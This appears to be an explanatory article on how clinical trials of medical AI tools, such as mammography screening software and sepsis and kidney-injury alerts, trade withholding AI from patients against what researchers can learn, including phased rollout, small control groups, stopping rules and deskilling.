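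Wilson also points out that a hospital may be able to switch on an alert for everyone with no real oversight, but struggle to get permission to study it. Refusing the waiver might not protect patients, because they could still get the untested alert. His ethics committee has worked with him on a way to continue such research with closer monitoring. *Researchers and IRBs reconsider minimal risk after trial results* reports that an outside board will decide at set points whether a study should go on.

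### Can researchers withhold less?

Each way of reducing the cost to patients gives up some knowledge.

| Method | Cost to patients | What researchers no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Use past cases | None | Whether patients' health improves, and how clinicians act when their decisions count |
| Show AI after a first read | Little, because every case gets AI before the final decision | How AI affects a clinician who sees it from the start, and whether patients do better than with no AI |
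| Phase in the AI | Patients treated early miss out | Long-term effects, because no unaided group remains |
| Withhold from a small share | Fewer patients miss out | Answers about rare outcomes within a reasonable time |
| Stop early if results are clear | Later patients are spared | The size of the effect with any precision, and slower outcomes |

**Showing AI after a first read.** *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, which used AI only after two radiologists had read each mammogram without it. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial that randomised 31,057 women, used matched pairs to compare one reader plus CAD with two readers. When the same mammogram gets both kinds of reading, a woman can benefit from whichever finds her cancer. Researchers can count the cancers each method finds but can't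 compare later interval cancers, because the same women had both readings. The programme also saves no staff time during the study.

**Phased introduction.** Introducing AI in phases often withholds it from as many patients as a trial that assigns them by coin flip. Under the plan that Arabi and colleagues published for the SCREEN sepsis trial, the first of nine groups of wards would have masked alerts for one of the ten periods, the second for two, and the last for nine. Alerts would therefore be masked for 45 of the 90 group-periods, or half. The advantage is that every ward is certain to have the alerts by the end.

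**Withholding from a small share.** Suppose MASAI had left only 10% of women unaided instead of 50%. The uncertainty in a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group. For a total of N patients with a share p unaided, the variance is roughly proportional to

1 / (p × (1 − p) × N).

With p at 0.5 this is 4/N, and with p at 0.1 it is about 11.1/N, so the trial would need about 2.8 times as many women for the same precision. It would enroll roughly 294,000 women, of whom 29,400 would be screened without AI. The control group would therefore shrink by 44%, rather than the 80% it would shrink if the trial stayed the same size, and the number of cancers missed at screening in that group would fall from about 75 to 42. At MASAI's pace, recruitment would take more than four and a half years instead of 20 months, and the software might well change in that time.

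**Stopping rules** work poorly when the important outcome takes years to appear. MASAI finished recruiting in December 2022, before its first participants had completed two years of follow-up, so a rule based on interval cancers could not have reduced the number of women screened without AI. A rule based on cancers found at screening could have stopped the trial sooner, but Sánchez reports that the difference in detection fell just short of significance in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women (p = 0.052).

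If the trial had stopped there with the same ratio of interval cancers, it would also have failed to show that AI was non-inferior. The confidence interval would have extended to an increase of about 24%, beyond the 20% limit.

An interim analysis can also miss harm in a small group. In the kidney trial, the outside board could recommend stopping for harm at p = 0.005 or for benefit at p = 0.001. The results met neither threshold at the halfway point, but the two non-teaching hospitals hadn't joined yet, and the board never analysed the hospitals separately.

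### When AI is already routine

Once hospitals use AI for everyone, an unaided arm becomes harder to justify and interpret. A patient who opted out of a trial like MASAI would then receive AI, so assigning her to the unaided arm would take away something she would otherwise have had. A screening programme that has cut its reading capacity by 44% may also have too few radiologists to read a control group's mammograms twice.

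Clinicians' unaided skill may also have changed. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Sánchez reports that doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also didn't involve radiologists, and Sánchez treats it as a signal for further research.

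If radiologists' skill does decline, a trial run years after they adopt AI will overstate what the AI has added. Suppose they found 74% of cancers before they had AI and 80% with it. Some years later, they still find 80% with AI but only 70% without it. A new trial would measure a benefit of 10 percentage points, although adopting the AI raised detection by only 6. The 10-point figure would be a fair estimate of how much detection would fall if the software broke down. Patients in the control group would get worse care than patients did before the AI arrived.

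Doctors can also gain skill during a trial. Wilson and colleagues enlarged theirs by 20% because doctors who saw alerts for some patients might learn to spot kidney injury in others, which would make the alerts look less useful. They found no sign that the alerts' effect changed over time. In image reading, a hospital could check for gains or losses in skill by recording radiologists' unaided performance before it adopts AI, then continuing to hide the output for a small random share of first reads. Patients would lose little if radiologists saw the output before making a final decision, and regular practice without AI might help radiologists keep their skills.
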